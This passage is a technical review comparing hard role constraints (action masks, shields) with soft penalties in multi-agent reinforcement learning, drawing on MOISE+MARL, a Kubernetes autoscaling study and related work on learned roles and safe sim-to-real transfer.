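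This reply doesn't reduce the effort of tuning, and it requires care when a system has several hard limits. A shield might permit only "wait" and "reverse" while a hard role permits only "fetch" and "drive forward". Each limit is reasonable alone, but no action satisfies both. The designer has to decide in advance which one to relax, as Amir and colleagues do when they let only the learned limit relax. In the warehouse, the designer should relax the role, so that the robot waits or reverses.

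## What experiments with assigned roles measured

The main MOISE+MARL experiments by Soulé and colleagues compared teams that had hard roles and mission bonuses with teams that had no roles or missions. The Kubernetes system uses the same combination of hard roles and mission bonuses, but its study also includes teams with soft roles, so it compares hard and soft roles directly.

### Four environments, with and without roles

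The main experiments used four simulated environments:

- In Predator-Prey, several predators cooperate to catch prey, with missions such as blocking escape routes.
- In Overcooked-AI, a cooking game, a chef cooks and assembles dishes, an assistant chops and supplies ingredients, and a server delivers the food.
- In a warehouse, transporters and inventory managers bring goods to the places that need them.
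- In a cyber-defence simulation, agents detect intrusions and protect networks of drones.

Soulé and colleagues first trained teams without roles, using four algorithms. MADDPG trains a deterministic policy for each agent using global information. MAPPO adapts a popular policy gradient method to teams. Q-Mix learns to combine the agents' separate Q-values into one value for the team, and COMA estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward. For each environment, the researchers took the algorithm that earned the highest reward and used it to train a second team with missions and with roles at a hardness of 1. They ran each combination of algorithm and environment on five parallel instances.

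A different algorithm came first in each environment. In the results below, the first number in each cell is for the team without roles or missions, and the second is for the team with both:

| Environment (algorithm) | Total reward | Standard deviation of reward | Violation rate after training | Organisational fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey (MADDPG) | 200.1 → 245.8 | 21.5 → 15.2 | 12.3% → 0% | 0.43 → 0.87 |
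| Overcooked-AI (MAPPO) | 348.2 → 391.2 | 15.6 → 10.4 | 7.1% → 0% | 0.48 → 0.91 |
| Warehouse (Q-Mix) | 257.4 → 307.1 | 18.9 → 13.8 | 7.8% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.90 |
| Cyber-defence (COMA) | 162.4 → 188.9 | 17.3 → 11.2 | 12.2% → 0% | 0.45 → 0.83 |

With assigned roles, reward rose by 12% to 23% and varied less between episodes. The choice of algorithm doesn't explain the gain, because the researchers picked the one that worked best without roles. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the teams.

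Each algorithm appears in only one environment in the table, so readers also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the task. The standard deviation fell by nearly the same amount with Q-Mix (27%) and MADDPG (29%), although Soulé and colleagues suggest that MADDPG and MAPPO gain more stability from roles than Q-Mix does.

Agents with fewer options earned more, even though removing options shouldn't improve the best possible policy. The unconstrained teams may have stopped improving before they found their best policies, while the smaller search helped the constrained teams get further. Another possible explanation is that the hard roles made up for the policies' lack of memory.

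A mask at a hardness of 1 makes violations impossible, so the violation rates of zero are not evidence of what the agents learned. The other teams had no roles to violate, so their rates presumably count actions outside the roles that the second team received. If so, agents without assigned roles still acted within those roles 88% to 93% of the time. The roles may have been broad, or they may have described what the agents would have learned anyway. In either case, they rarely ruled out what an unconstrained agent would do, which makes these environments an easy test for hard constraints. A harder test would use roles that exclude the best joint policy, as in the example where two warehouse robots earn more by swapping jobs.

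Because the researchers' roles covered every observation, the experiments also never tested what happens when a hard role permits no action.

### How the researchers infer organisational fit

Organisational fit measures how closely the behaviour of trained agents resembles a set of stable roles and goals. To calculate it, Soulé and colleagues developed Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL (TEMM), which looks for patterns in the agents' histories from test episodes. It works in three stages:

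1. TEMM looks for roles by grouping similar histories and finding the longest sequence that all the histories in a group share. Suppose a robot waits, picks up an item, drives and puts it down in one episode. In another, it picks up an item, drives, puts it down and then waits. The shared sequence is "pick up, drive, put down", which TEMM treats as a role. The structural fit depends on how close the agents' actual sequences are to those of the inferred roles.
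2. TEMM looks for goals by recording what the whole team observes at each step of successful episodes. It groups similar paths through these observations and picks out situations that the team regularly passes through, such as every parcel having reached the packing bench. The functional fit depends on how close the team's observations come to these goals.
3. TEMM adds the structural and functional fit to give the organisational fit.

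TEMM uses two standard grouping techniques. Hierarchical clustering arranges the histories in a tree, with the most similar ones on neighbouring branches, and K-means sorts observations into a chosen number of groups around their averages. The researchers set the parameters of both by hand and recommend manually removing any remaining noise. These choices can affect the score. In the extreme case, every history has its own group and matches its inferred role perfectly.

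TEMM measures fit against roles that it inferred from the agents' own behaviour, so agents can have a high fit without following the roles they were given. If the fetcher always packed and the packer always fetched, their fit could be high even though both robots violated their roles. The researchers therefore report a separate consistency score, which compares the inferred roles and goals with the assigned ones. It ranged from 0.76 in cyber-defence to 0.89 in Overcooked-AI.

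### Did the roles or the missions raise the reward?

The second team in each environment received hard roles and soft missions together, so the first comparison can't show which of them helped. Soulé and colleagues also ran a version called AGR+MARL in three of the environments. It is based on Agent/Group/Role, an older organisational model, and uses roles without explicit goals. The table gives the total reward, with the gain over teams that had neither roles nor missions in brackets:

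| Environment | Neither | Roles only | Roles and missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 200.1 | 208.4 (+4.1%) | 245.8 (+22.8%) |
| Overcooked-AI | 348.2 | 348.9 (+0.2%) | 391.2 (+12.3%) |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 (+8.2%) | 307.1 (+19.3%) |

Roles alone produced 18% of the full gain in Predator-Prey, 2% in Overcooked-AI and 43% in the warehouse. In Overcooked-AI, the difference of 0.7 is far smaller than the standard deviation of 15.6 between episodes. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the missions, which are soft constraints that work only through the reward. This weakens the results as evidence for enforcing roles.

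The comparison has three gaps. First, it didn't include a team with missions but no roles. Missions might work just as well without roles, or they might help only when each agent already has a limited job.

Second, the researchers don't specify the hardness of the roles in AGR+MARL. The framework's default is 1, but if these roles were softer, the two versions differed in role hardness as well as in their missions.

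Third, the researchers don't specify whether the total reward includes mission bonuses. They define it as a measure of success at the environment's own goals, which suggests that it excludes them. But the software adds the bonuses to the reward before the learning algorithm receives it, so a programmer could easily record the total with bonuses included. In that case, the Overcooked-AI team could have scored 42 points more with missions than with roles alone without serving any more dishes.

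Fit followed a similar pattern, rising by 0.10 to 0.13 with roles alone and by a further 0.29 to 0.33 when missions were added. The robustness score, which measures performance in a series of difficult scenarios, rose by exactly 0.04 with roles and by another 0.14 with missions in all three environments. Identical increases are unusual for three different tasks, each with its own algorithm, and the researchers don't explain them.

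### The missing results for soft roles

Soulé and colleagues report that agents violated their roles more often at lower hardness. At a hardness of 0, the violation rate was 7.1% in Overcooked-AI and 7.8% in the warehouse, the same as for the teams with no roles.

The simplest explanation is that the researchers counted the teams without roles as having a hardness of 0. If so, they didn't test soft roles here. They may instead have trained separate teams whose penalties had no effect, which could happen if the software weighted the penalty as the paper's text describes instead of following its formula.

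Under either explanation, the figures don't show what a working penalty would achieve. The researchers also don't report the rewards earned at lower levels of hardness, so a soft team might have earned more or less than the hard team's 391.2 in Overcooked-AI.

### Hard, soft and no roles on a Kubernetes cluster

The Kubernetes study by Soulé and colleagues does report separate results for soft roles. In this system, KARMA, the agents adjusted the number of copies of each service on a one-machine test cluster. They had four roles:

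- The Bottleneck Manager responds when, for example, more than 30 requests are waiting for a service.
- The DDoS Manager responds to sudden surges in traffic that suggest a denial-of-service attack.
- The Failure Manager removes and restarts copies that keep crashing.
- The Resource Manager removes copies of less important services when total processor use exceeds 90%, but always leaves at least one copy of each.

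Some of these roles already contain much of an engineer's solution. The Resource Manager's role, for example, specifies when to act and what to do. The researchers acknowledge that writing such roles depends heavily on expert knowledge.

The agents trained in a simulated copy of the cluster. If the researchers had recorded the same situation and actions on the real cluster, the simulation reproduced the recorded outcome. Otherwise, a neural network predicted the outcome. An opposing agent learned to disrupt the services by changing the incoming traffic and corrupting data. The defenders' reward gave equal weight to five measures, including the share of requests answered and the share of copies still working. By the researchers' measure, performance on the real cluster was 94.9% of performance in the simulation. Without the neural network, the figure was 83.5%.

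The researchers tested the system on bottlenecks, attacks, crashes, resource shortages and a mixture of all four. These are the results for the multi-agent teams:

| Measure | No roles or missions | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered, all scenarios | 87.7% | 82.0% | 90.9% |
| Compliance with the latency limit, all scenarios | 81.5% | 74.7% | 85.7% |
| Requests left waiting, all scenarios | 9.3% | 15.0% | 5.9% |
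| Recovery time after an attack | 43.5 s | 38.8 s | 33.0 s |
| Services available during an attack | 82.0% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Standard deviation of reward, mixed scenario | 10.7% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Alignment with roles and missions | – | 85.3% | 96.2% |

Hard constraints gave the best result on every measure. Soft constraints helped during attacks and made rewards steadier, but across all scenarios the team with soft constraints answered fewer requests than the team with no roles or missions. The researchers say that exploratory actions sometimes delayed the soft-constraint team's responses to attacks, but don't discuss why that team answered fewer requests overall.

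That result is surprising because the soft team could, in principle, have behaved exactly like the hard team. It would then have answered more requests, earned the bonuses for permitted actions and avoided the penalties. Its low score therefore seems to reflect a failure to learn this better policy. Longer training or a different penalty might have narrowed the gap.

The experiment doesn't test this. The researchers report only one soft version and don't give the size of its bonuses and penalties. They also used an automated search to adjust the training settings and the roles. If that search used the default hardness of 1, it may have produced roles that suit hard constraints better. The two versions may also have differed in their missions. The researchers describe the hard version as strictly enforcing both roles and missions, although missions in this framework only change the reward.

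The figures are averages over ten evaluation runs. In the mixed scenario, the share of requests answered had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points between runs. The hard team's 8.9-point lead over the soft team is large by comparison, while its lead over the team with no roles is 3.2 points. But evaluation runs can all use the same trained agents, so retraining might give different results.

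Dividing the work between agents improved performance more than assigning them roles. Without roles, a single agent answered 72.6% of requests and a team answered 87.7%. Hard constraints raised the team's rate by 3.2 points and the single agent's by 8.2 points, to 80.8%. The team without roles also outperformed AWARE, the best existing autoscaler in the comparison, which answered 80.6%.

The paper's text misreports some of these results. It gives recovery times of 38.8 seconds for AWARE and 43.5 seconds for Rlad-core, another existing autoscaler, but the results table lists those times for the soft team and the team without roles, respectively. The table gives 49.5 seconds for AWARE and 37.4 seconds for Rlad-core, so Rlad-core recovered slightly faster than the soft team.

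Agents with hard roles were also easier to tell apart. The researchers grouped the agents' action sequences using dynamic time warping, a measure that can stretch one sequence to line it up with another. It ignores how long each stage lasts, so "add a copy, add a copy, wait" and "add a copy, wait, wait" count as identical. The groups matched distinct roles with a purity of 89.4% for hard constraints, 70.1% for soft ones and 62.7% for no roles. The higher purity for hard constraints is partly a direct effect of the masks, since agents allowed different actions will produce different sequences.

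### How much faster teams learned

Hard roles have a more consistent effect on learning speed. In the Kubernetes study, the team with hard constraints reached stable performance after 950 training episodes, compared with 1,800 for the team without roles. Training took 1.5 hours instead of 4. Soulé and colleagues don't give a training time for the soft team, so it is unclear whether penalties and bonuses would have shortened training by a similar amount.

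In the main MOISE+MARL experiments, adding roles and missions raised the convergence rate, a score for how quickly a team reaches stable performance, from 0.65–0.75 to 0.85–0.92. Roles alone accounted for half of the increase in Predator-Prey but only a seventh in the warehouse. Preliminary results suggested that training time grows almost in proportion to the number of constraints, so a very detailed organisation could lose some of the time it saves.

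The largest savings come from the group's earlier method, the Assisted MAS Organization Engineering Approach (AOMEA), which restricts actions but has no soft roles. Soulé and colleagues tested it with no constraints, with partial constraints and with complete policies written by hand. They measured how long the agents took to reach a set reward. In the table, a ratio of 4.7 means that agents without constraints took 4.7 times as long:

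| Environment | No constraints compared with partial | Partial constraints compared with complete | Stability with partial constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistons moving a ball | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| Predators led by one of their number | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| Knights and archers fighting zombies | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| Drones defending a network | 12.0 | 3.3 | 0.36 |

The researchers measured stability by varying the environment and comparing the agents' average performance with their best. Partial constraints gave the drones the largest gain in how quickly they reached a set reward, but the drones also had the lowest stability, which the researchers take as a sign that they struggled to find strategies that worked in general. Reaching a set reward quickly therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. The researchers add that agents without constraints may eventually outperform partly constrained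 ones, because training can fit a policy to the task more finely than a designer's rules can.

In the later experiments, constrained teams earned more reward than unconstrained ones in all four environments. The missions may explain part of this difference, since AOMEA had no goal bonuses and roles alone added little reward in those experiments.

Soulé and colleagues also used AOMEA in the opposite direction, to learn from agents trained without constraints. In the drone environment, no clear roles emerged, but some useful patterns did. A drone near a suspicious neighbour, for example, tended to switch off its communications and turn them on again later. The researchers wrote a simple decision tree based on such patterns, which scored about −2,000, close to the five best scores in the public challenge that the environment came from. A designer who doesn't know which roles to assign could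 start by letting agents train freely and then turning useful patterns in their behaviour into rules.

Soulé has since extended this work into a full design method, MOISE+MARL Assisted MAS Design (MAMAD), which covers modelling the environment, training agents with roles and missions, analysing their behaviour and transferring them to a real system. MAMAD treats design as a search for the joint policy that earns the most reward while respecting the assigned roles and goals. Soulé reports that the resulting teams perform as expected and meet the design requirements, but this general finding doesn't separate the effects of hard and soft roles.

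All three studies have Julien Soulé, Jean-Paul Jamont and Michel Occello among their authors, so the experiments are also not independent of one another. Jamont and Occello supervised Soulé's doctoral thesis on multi-agent cyber-defence, according to their laboratory's announcement, *PhD Defence "On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System"* (LCIS, 2025). The same group designed the roles, the software and the measure of organisational fit, so a replication by other researchers would be especially valuable.

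## Which approach finds better policies

The experiments by Soulé and colleagues provide little evidence about the most difficult case for hard constraints, in which the best joint policy breaks the roles. Supporters of soft constraints object that a ban can remove the best policy, and that no amount of training will then recover it. Supporters of hard constraints can reply that removing actions speeds up the search, and that agents may never learn the best policy even if it remains available.

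### Why the robots may never learn to swap

In the warehouse, the team earns 8 if both robots keep to their roles, 10 if both abandon them and 0 if only one does. Under hard roles, it earns 8 every round from the start. Untrained robots that choose at random earn (8 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4.5 on average. Over a thousand rounds of such exploration, the team earns 3,500 less than it would under hard roles. If the robots then learn to swap jobs, they earn 2 more per round than hard roles allow and need another 1,750 rounds to make up the difference.

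Whether they learn to swap depends on how often each robot sees the other leave its role. Suppose the packer keeps to its role with probability p, and the team pays a penalty c for each robot that leaves. Ignoring the packer's own penalties, which are the same either way, the fetcher can expect:

- 8p if it keeps to its role;
- 10(1 − p) − c if it leaves.

Leaving pays only if

p < (10 − c) / 18

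Without a penalty, the threshold is about 0.56. Untrained robots start just below it, at p = 0.5, where leaving a role is worth 5 and keeping it is worth 4, so they may well learn to swap. A penalty c above 1 lowers the threshold below 0.5, and the same robots will tend to learn their roles instead.

If a team already conforms at p = 0.9, however, keeping to the role is worth 7.2 and leaving is worth 1, even without a penalty. Joint departures are too rare to make up for the failed ones, as they are at an intermediate hardness, so each robot learns to leave less often. An untrained team can also start at p = 0.9 if nine of each robot's ten actions belong to its role and it chooses among all ten at random.

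Allowing agents to explore outside their roles is therefore not enough when they must leave those roles together to do better. Soft constraints work better when one agent can improve the result alone. Suppose the fetcher could raise the team's reward from 8 to 9 by taking a shortcut that its role forbids, while the packer keeps to its role. The fetcher can learn to take the shortcut if the penalty for breaking its role is below 1, whereas a hard constraint would permanently rule it out.

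*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that a central planner can treat a game with a shared reward as a single-agent problem in which each option is a joint action. Such a planner would compare 10 with 8 and choose the swap, but robots that learn separately don't make that comparison.

Garrido-Merchán adds that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which may not be the one with the highest payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Suppose each warehouse robot incurs only its own penalty of 1.5. If both leave their roles, each receives 8.5, compared with 8 if both keep them. But against a partner that leaves half the time, leaving is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and keeping is worth 4. Noisy learners would then tend to keep their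 roles, although both would receive more by swapping.

### Exploring more optimistically

In some games, the best joint action is hard to learn even for agents that begin with no preference. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two agents and three actions each. The team earns 8 if both agents choose the first action, loses 12 if only one does, and otherwise earns 0. With a partner that chooses at random, the first action earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, while each of the others averages −4. After training with Q-Mix, the estimated value of both agents choosing the first action was −7.76, although it earns 8.

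Zhang and colleagues trace part of the error to exploration, because each joint action influences the estimates in proportion to how often the agents try it. To correct this, they add a second set of estimates that track the highest return each action can achieve and never fall. The agents use these optimistic estimates to choose actions when they explore. In the warehouse, a single joint departure would raise the optimistic estimate for leaving to 10, compared with 8 for keeping. The exploring robots would then leave more often.

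This should help most early in training, when agents explore on most steps. If a conforming team explores on only 10% of its steps, p is at least 0.9, so leaving still looks worse to each robot. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the general idea with a two-agent grid world. Ordinary learners tended to settle at a safe but inferior position, because a partner's mistake near the best position would bring a penalty of 10. Optimistic updates made them more likely to reach the best position. Neither method could find the best policy under a hard role that excludes it.

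### When a ban costs nothing

If the robots earned 6 instead of 10 by swapping, the designer's roles would be the best arrangement. Hard roles would then exclude only worse arrangements and spare the team an exploration phase with an average reward of only 3.5. They would also prevent the robots from getting stuck in a habit of swapping. If each robot kept to its role on only 20% of rounds, leaving its role would earn 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 on average, and keeping it would earn 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. Without constraints, the robots would probably go on swapping and earn 6.

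Designers can sometimes prove that banning certain actions is harmless. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) considers a car factory where cars wait in several lanes before being painted, and the goal is to change colour as rarely as possible. The paper proves that releasing a car of the current colour, if one is available, is always an optimal move. A mask that enforces this rule therefore still allows at least one optimal policy.

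### Masks and penalties compared

The clearest comparison of masks with penalties comes from the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used. An agent had 500,000 training steps to learn to harvest resources, earning 1 for collecting each resource and 1 for returning it to base. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, over four training runs:

| Map | Mask | No penalty | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 1 | Mask removed after training |
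|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.3 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 17.4 |

A penalty of 0.01 matched the mask on the smallest map, but no penalty worked on the larger ones. With a penalty of 1, agents on the three smaller maps learned to avoid invalid units entirely, but they did not learn the task and earned almost no reward.

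These results concern the speed of the search. Invalid actions do nothing in this game, so banning them couldn't exclude a good policy. The masked agents also didn't always find the best policy. On the smallest map, agents trained with a faulty version of masking, which updated the policy using the unmasked probabilities, earned 59.6 by crossing the map to collect more resources.

Newer experiments show a smaller advantage for masks. Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents with and without masks in Craftax, a crafting and dungeon game with 43 actions. Masks raised the final score by 1.6 to 3.5 points, depending on the type of neural network. One network scored 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without. In a simpler version of the game, masks changed the score by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. The comparison was with unmasked agents, so it doesn't show what a well-chosen penalty would have achieved.

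Training without masks mostly delayed learning. For more than 100 million frames, the unmasked agents chose "descend" with a probability below 1% when standing on a staircase. They recovered once they had reached enough staircases to learn the action's value. Zabounidis and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Hou and colleagues, in which masks outperformed penalties by more than 50%.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* argues that penalties teach rules slowly because they mix a fixed fact, whether an action is permitted, with a reward that varies by chance. If the reward has a standard deviation of 5, an agent must try an action about 100 times before a penalty of 1 is twice the standard error of the average reward. If the software reported violations separately, one attempt would be enough.

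Agents trained with a mask can lose its benefits when they act without it. On the largest map, Huang and Ontañón's agents kept 43% of their reward without the mask. In Craftax, removing the mask cut the score to −0.9 with all three types of network. Even the best agents that learned to predict valid actions scored 48.8 with exact masks but 43.2 with predicted ones, slightly below the 43.9 of agents trained without a mask. A designer who plans to remove hard roles after training therefore can't assume that the agents will keep the benefits.

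### When human knowledge helps and when it hurts

Roles usually express a designer's judgement about which actions are sensible, so they are more like action masks built from human knowledge than masks that remove impossible moves. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Mirko Stappert and colleagues tested masks built from human knowledge on three business problems, each with a single agent.

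In the first problem, the paint shop, the masks enforced rules such as releasing a car of the current colour, while the unmasked agent was penalised 10 points for each impossible move. All the masks together roughly halved the number of colour changes with the largest buffer, which had eight lanes of eight cars, but made almost no difference with a 2×2 buffer. In the medium-sized test, the unmasked agent needed 500,000 steps to achieve a positive reward, whereas agents that couldn't make impossible moves achieved one from the first episode.

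In the second problem, an agent had to keep a company's electricity use below a limit of 1.24 by turning off the air conditioning. It could turn it off for only three of the day's 96 quarter-hours, and it didn't learn whether it had succeeded until the end of the day. An agent that chooses at random uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half. Without a mask, the trained agents never succeeded.

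The successful masks let the agent turn off the air conditioning only when forecast use was high. With perfect forecasts, the agent still never succeeded at a threshold of 0.6, but it succeeded 56% of the time at 0.8 and every time at 1 and 1.2. The loose restriction therefore did not help, and the strictest one nearly determined the correct actions in advance. With less accurate forecasts, the agent succeeded on only 34% to 85% of days, even with the strictest mask.

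The third problem shows a mask making the result worse. An agent decided how much stock to order, and paid 1 for each item left in storage and either 1 or 4 for each missed sale. A common rule is to order enough to bring current stock and pending orders up to a fixed level. One mask kept orders within ten items of the rule's recommendation, and the other prohibited smaller orders than the rule recommended. These were the average costs:

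| Cost of a missed sale | Delivery times | No mask | Orders near the rule | Orders at or above the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The rule gets closer to the best policy as missed sales become more expensive. When a missed sale cost 4, the masks reduced costs by 2% to 5%. When it cost 1, the masks raised costs by 4% to 16%, even though Stappert and colleagues had used the best stock level for that cost. Stappert and colleagues describe training one policy for each setting, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. They didn't test rewards for following the same rules, but call for that comparison.

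### Wrong, incomplete and outdated roles

The reward lost by imposing hard roles is the difference between the reward of the best policy overall and that of the best policy the roles permit. This loss depends on how the designer defined the roles, and a better learning algorithm can't reduce it. It is zero if the roles permit at least one optimal policy.

Some roles, like those in the warehouse, are wrong from the start. Others are incomplete, and their effect depends on what the software does when no rule applies. Stappert and colleagues' masks permit every action in such situations, so a missing rule may slow the search but can't exclude a good policy. A hard role in MOISE+MARL permits no action when none of its rules apply. A designer who wants to ban only what is known to be bad needs a default that permits everything else.

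Roles can also become outdated. Suppose swapping was worth 6 when the designer wrote the roles, but a new layout raises its value to v. Under hard roles, the team can't respond. Under soft roles it is free to respond, but by then it has learned to conform. Without a penalty, leaving becomes worthwhile to either robot only if

v > 8p / (1 − p)

The swap must be worth more than 72 at p = 0.9, or more than 152 at p = 0.95, before either robot has a reason to leave more often. Soft roles therefore don't correct themselves when the robots would have to change together. The designer would have to restart exploration or make the robots explore together.

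Stappert and colleagues suggest that a business can correct a trained policy by giving it a new mask, without retraining. This is a reasonable way to ban an action that turns out to be bad, but a less promising way to restore one that the old mask removed, because the agent has never learned when to use it. The Craftax agents' performance, for example, collapsed when their masks were removed.

### Roles that agents learn

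If the main danger is wrong roles, agents can learn their own. ROMA (2020) infers roles from what each agent observes over time and uses them to shape policies without removing actions. RODE also learns roles but uses them to remove actions, which makes it a test of whether a hard constraint can work without roles defined by a designer.

*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) first trains a network to predict how an action will change an agent's observations and the team's reward. After 50,000 of about two million training steps, it groups actions with similar predicted effects, and these groups stay fixed. On a StarCraft map with identical enemies, the groups were attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. On a map with two types of enemy, it put attacks on each type in separate groups.

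RODE did best on 10 of 14 maps, including all nine of the benchmark's hard and super hard maps. On the five easy maps, it typically needed more training than other methods, perhaps because those maps require little exploration. Wang and colleagues also tested RODE with parts removed on the three most difficult maps. When every role permitted all actions and the networks no longer used the predicted effects, performance fell to about the level of Q-Mix. RODE also couldn't beat Q-Mix when each role permitted a random subset of actions. Restricting actions therefore produced most of the gain, but only when the restrictions suited the task.

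The random subsets are the best available evidence on badly chosen hard roles. They also suggest testing hand-written roles against random roles of the same size. If both perform equally well, the designer's knowledge has added nothing. Soulé and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

Learned roles don't have to remove actions. Matsuyama, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CORD*, train a controller that gives each agent a role as an extra input to its policy. Additional rewards encourage the controller to assign varied roles and to take the other agents into account. In one test, agents collected resources and defended a base. They trained in teams of two to four, and then some of them joined unfamiliar teammates in teams of five:

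| How agents received their roles | Reward on training tasks | Reward with unfamiliar teammates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9 | 110.0 |
| From the controller, without additional rewards | 115.5 | 93.0 |
| From the controller, with additional rewards | 138.5 | 139.2 |

Random roles were much worse on the training tasks but beat the simpler controller when teammates were unfamiliar. Roles learned from the task reward alone can therefore fit one team too closely. ROMA scored only 52.5 with unfamiliar teammates. CORD's controller periodically needs information from the whole team even after training, which is a practical drawback.

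Matsuyama and colleagues argue that roles fixed in advance make agents less adaptable, and Wang and colleagues argue similarly. Neither group tested roles written by hand. The nearest comparison is between CORD and ALMA. In ALMA, people define the subtasks and agents learn who should do each one. ALMA scored 54.9 with unfamiliar teammates, but its results varied widely between runs. In 12 StarCraft tests with new teams or teammates, CORD did best in eight and ALMA in two. This is weak evidence against human-defined roles, because ALMA and CORD differ in many other ways.

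Designers still influence what agents learn when the agents learn their own roles. *R3DM* (2025), which rewards agents for behaving differently in different roles, requires the designer to choose the number of roles. If that number is too small, one role may have to cover two jobs that would be easier to learn separately.

RODE is more directly relevant to the warehouse, because its roles are strict but its agents can switch roles. Every action belongs to at least one role, so an agent that can't attack now may be able to after the next role selection. In the warehouse, the jobs were sound, but the designer gave each one to the wrong robot. With two robots and two roles, there are only two assignments, so the designer could train the team once with each and keep the one that earns 10.

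Eight robots can fill eight roles in 40,320 ways, too many to train separately. A learned selector could search among these assignments, with each role still enforced as a hard constraint. The agents would then have to coordinate their choice of roles, because agents that choose at the same time may all pick the same one. Wang and colleagues address this by training the selector on the team's reward. Each choice also lasts for several steps, so the agents have fewer decisions to coordinate than if they could change roles at any step.

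## Which approach keeps agents safe, during training and afterwards

A team can earn a high final reward even if it broke several robots in training or will abandon its roles once the designer removes the action masks. Safety depends on how many violations occur while the agents learn, whether keeping to the roles prevents harm, and whether the agents still keep to them when nothing forces them to. Hard constraints are clearly better at preventing violations during learning. But a team can crash even when every agent keeps to its role, and agents trained with a mask sometimes behave worse without it than agents that never had one.

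### Learning a rule by breaking it

A mask can prevent violations from the first step of training, whereas an agent with a soft role has to break a rule to discover the penalty. A neural network can generalise from one violation to similar situations, so the agent doesn't have to try every forbidden action everywhere.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP*, a paper from October 2026, calculates how much an agent must lose through this kind of learning in an idealised case. The agent starts without a mask. A list of d numbers describes each combination of situation and action. The rule multiplies each number by a weight that the agent doesn't know, adds up the results, and permits the action if the total is positive. Whenever the agent tries an action, it learns the exact total. If the action was forbidden, the episode also ends, and the agent loses any reward it could still have earned.

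Suppose two numbers describe each action. The agent tries an action described by (1, 2) and gets a weighted total of −0.6, so that action was forbidden. It then tries one described by (1, 0) and gets 0.4, so that one is permitted. The first weight must be 0.4 and the second −0.5, so the agent can work out whether any other action is permitted without trying it. In general, when d numbers describe each action, d sufficiently different attempts are enough to identify the rule. An agent that avoids every action it can already tell is forbidden therefore makes at most d mistakes.

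In some environments, no algorithm can avoid most of this cost. Let the agent play T episodes of H steps each, with a reward of at most 1 per step. The paper constructs a case in which any algorithm can be made to lose, on average and compared with the best policy, at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

With H = 20, d = 50 and at least 49 episodes, the loss is 5 × 49 = 245. The case resembles a room with many doors, only one of which is permitted. Nothing distinguishes the doors beforehand, so the agent has to try them at random, and each wrong door uses up a whole episode.

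A fairly simple algorithm comes close to this limit. It acts on the most favourable rule that fits its observations so far, and it loses at most H · min(T, d), or 1,000 in the example. Both bounds grow in proportion to H and d, so a better algorithm could reduce the worst-case loss by at most a factor of about four.

The paper considers the worst case a poor benchmark, because many environments offer ways to learn that lose less reward. In a variation on the room, some doors lead to a long passage where an agent earns almost as much as on the best route. The passage ends at more doors that obey the same rule, so the agent can collect nearly all its reward before testing a door on the last step. This saves reward but doesn't make the test safer, because a robot that goes off a cliff behind a wrong door breaks whether it tries the door at the start or the end of its shift.

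Penalties are noisier than the feedback these bounds assume, and *Confessions of a Masked MDP* calls them "fundamentally flawed" for learning what is permitted. It also notes that constrained learning usually controls the expected number of violations, even though an agent need not repeat a violation once it has been identified. If a designer can write down the roles, they can supply the mask directly, and the agent doesn't have to learn what is permitted.

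In experiments, shields have prevented violations that penalties did not. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained single agents on six grid tasks, such as evading a faster robot or crossing a maze of traps. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 of the 5,000 training episodes contained a violation, even though most of the tasks penalised failure; with a shield, none did. Building the shield required knowing which moves were possible in the environment, but not how likely they were.

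### Training in simulation

Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so a designer can let agents commit thousands of them and then install the finished policy on real robots. This removes the strongest objection to soft constraints during training, but the robots' safety then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real system.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound for a method that uses real-world samples to estimate how the real system behaves:

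real cost ≤ training budget + L × ε

Here ε is the average error in the estimate, and L measures how quickly the expected cost can grow with that error. If the budget is 10 violations, L is 4 and ε is 0.5, the bound is 12. With a budget of zero, the bound would still be 2, so a policy with no expected violations in simulation may commit some in reality.

Other researchers try to keep agents within the limit despite the mismatch. *SPiDR* (2025) presents a method for meeting a safety limit in reality without any practice there. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) tests each new policy before it replaces the current one. The test can require more data when the gap between simulator and reality is larger or the safety margin in the simulator is smaller. In the paper's experiments, this method met its safety requirement in every environment and earned more reward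 than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. One of the others was also safe but barely improved on its starting policy.

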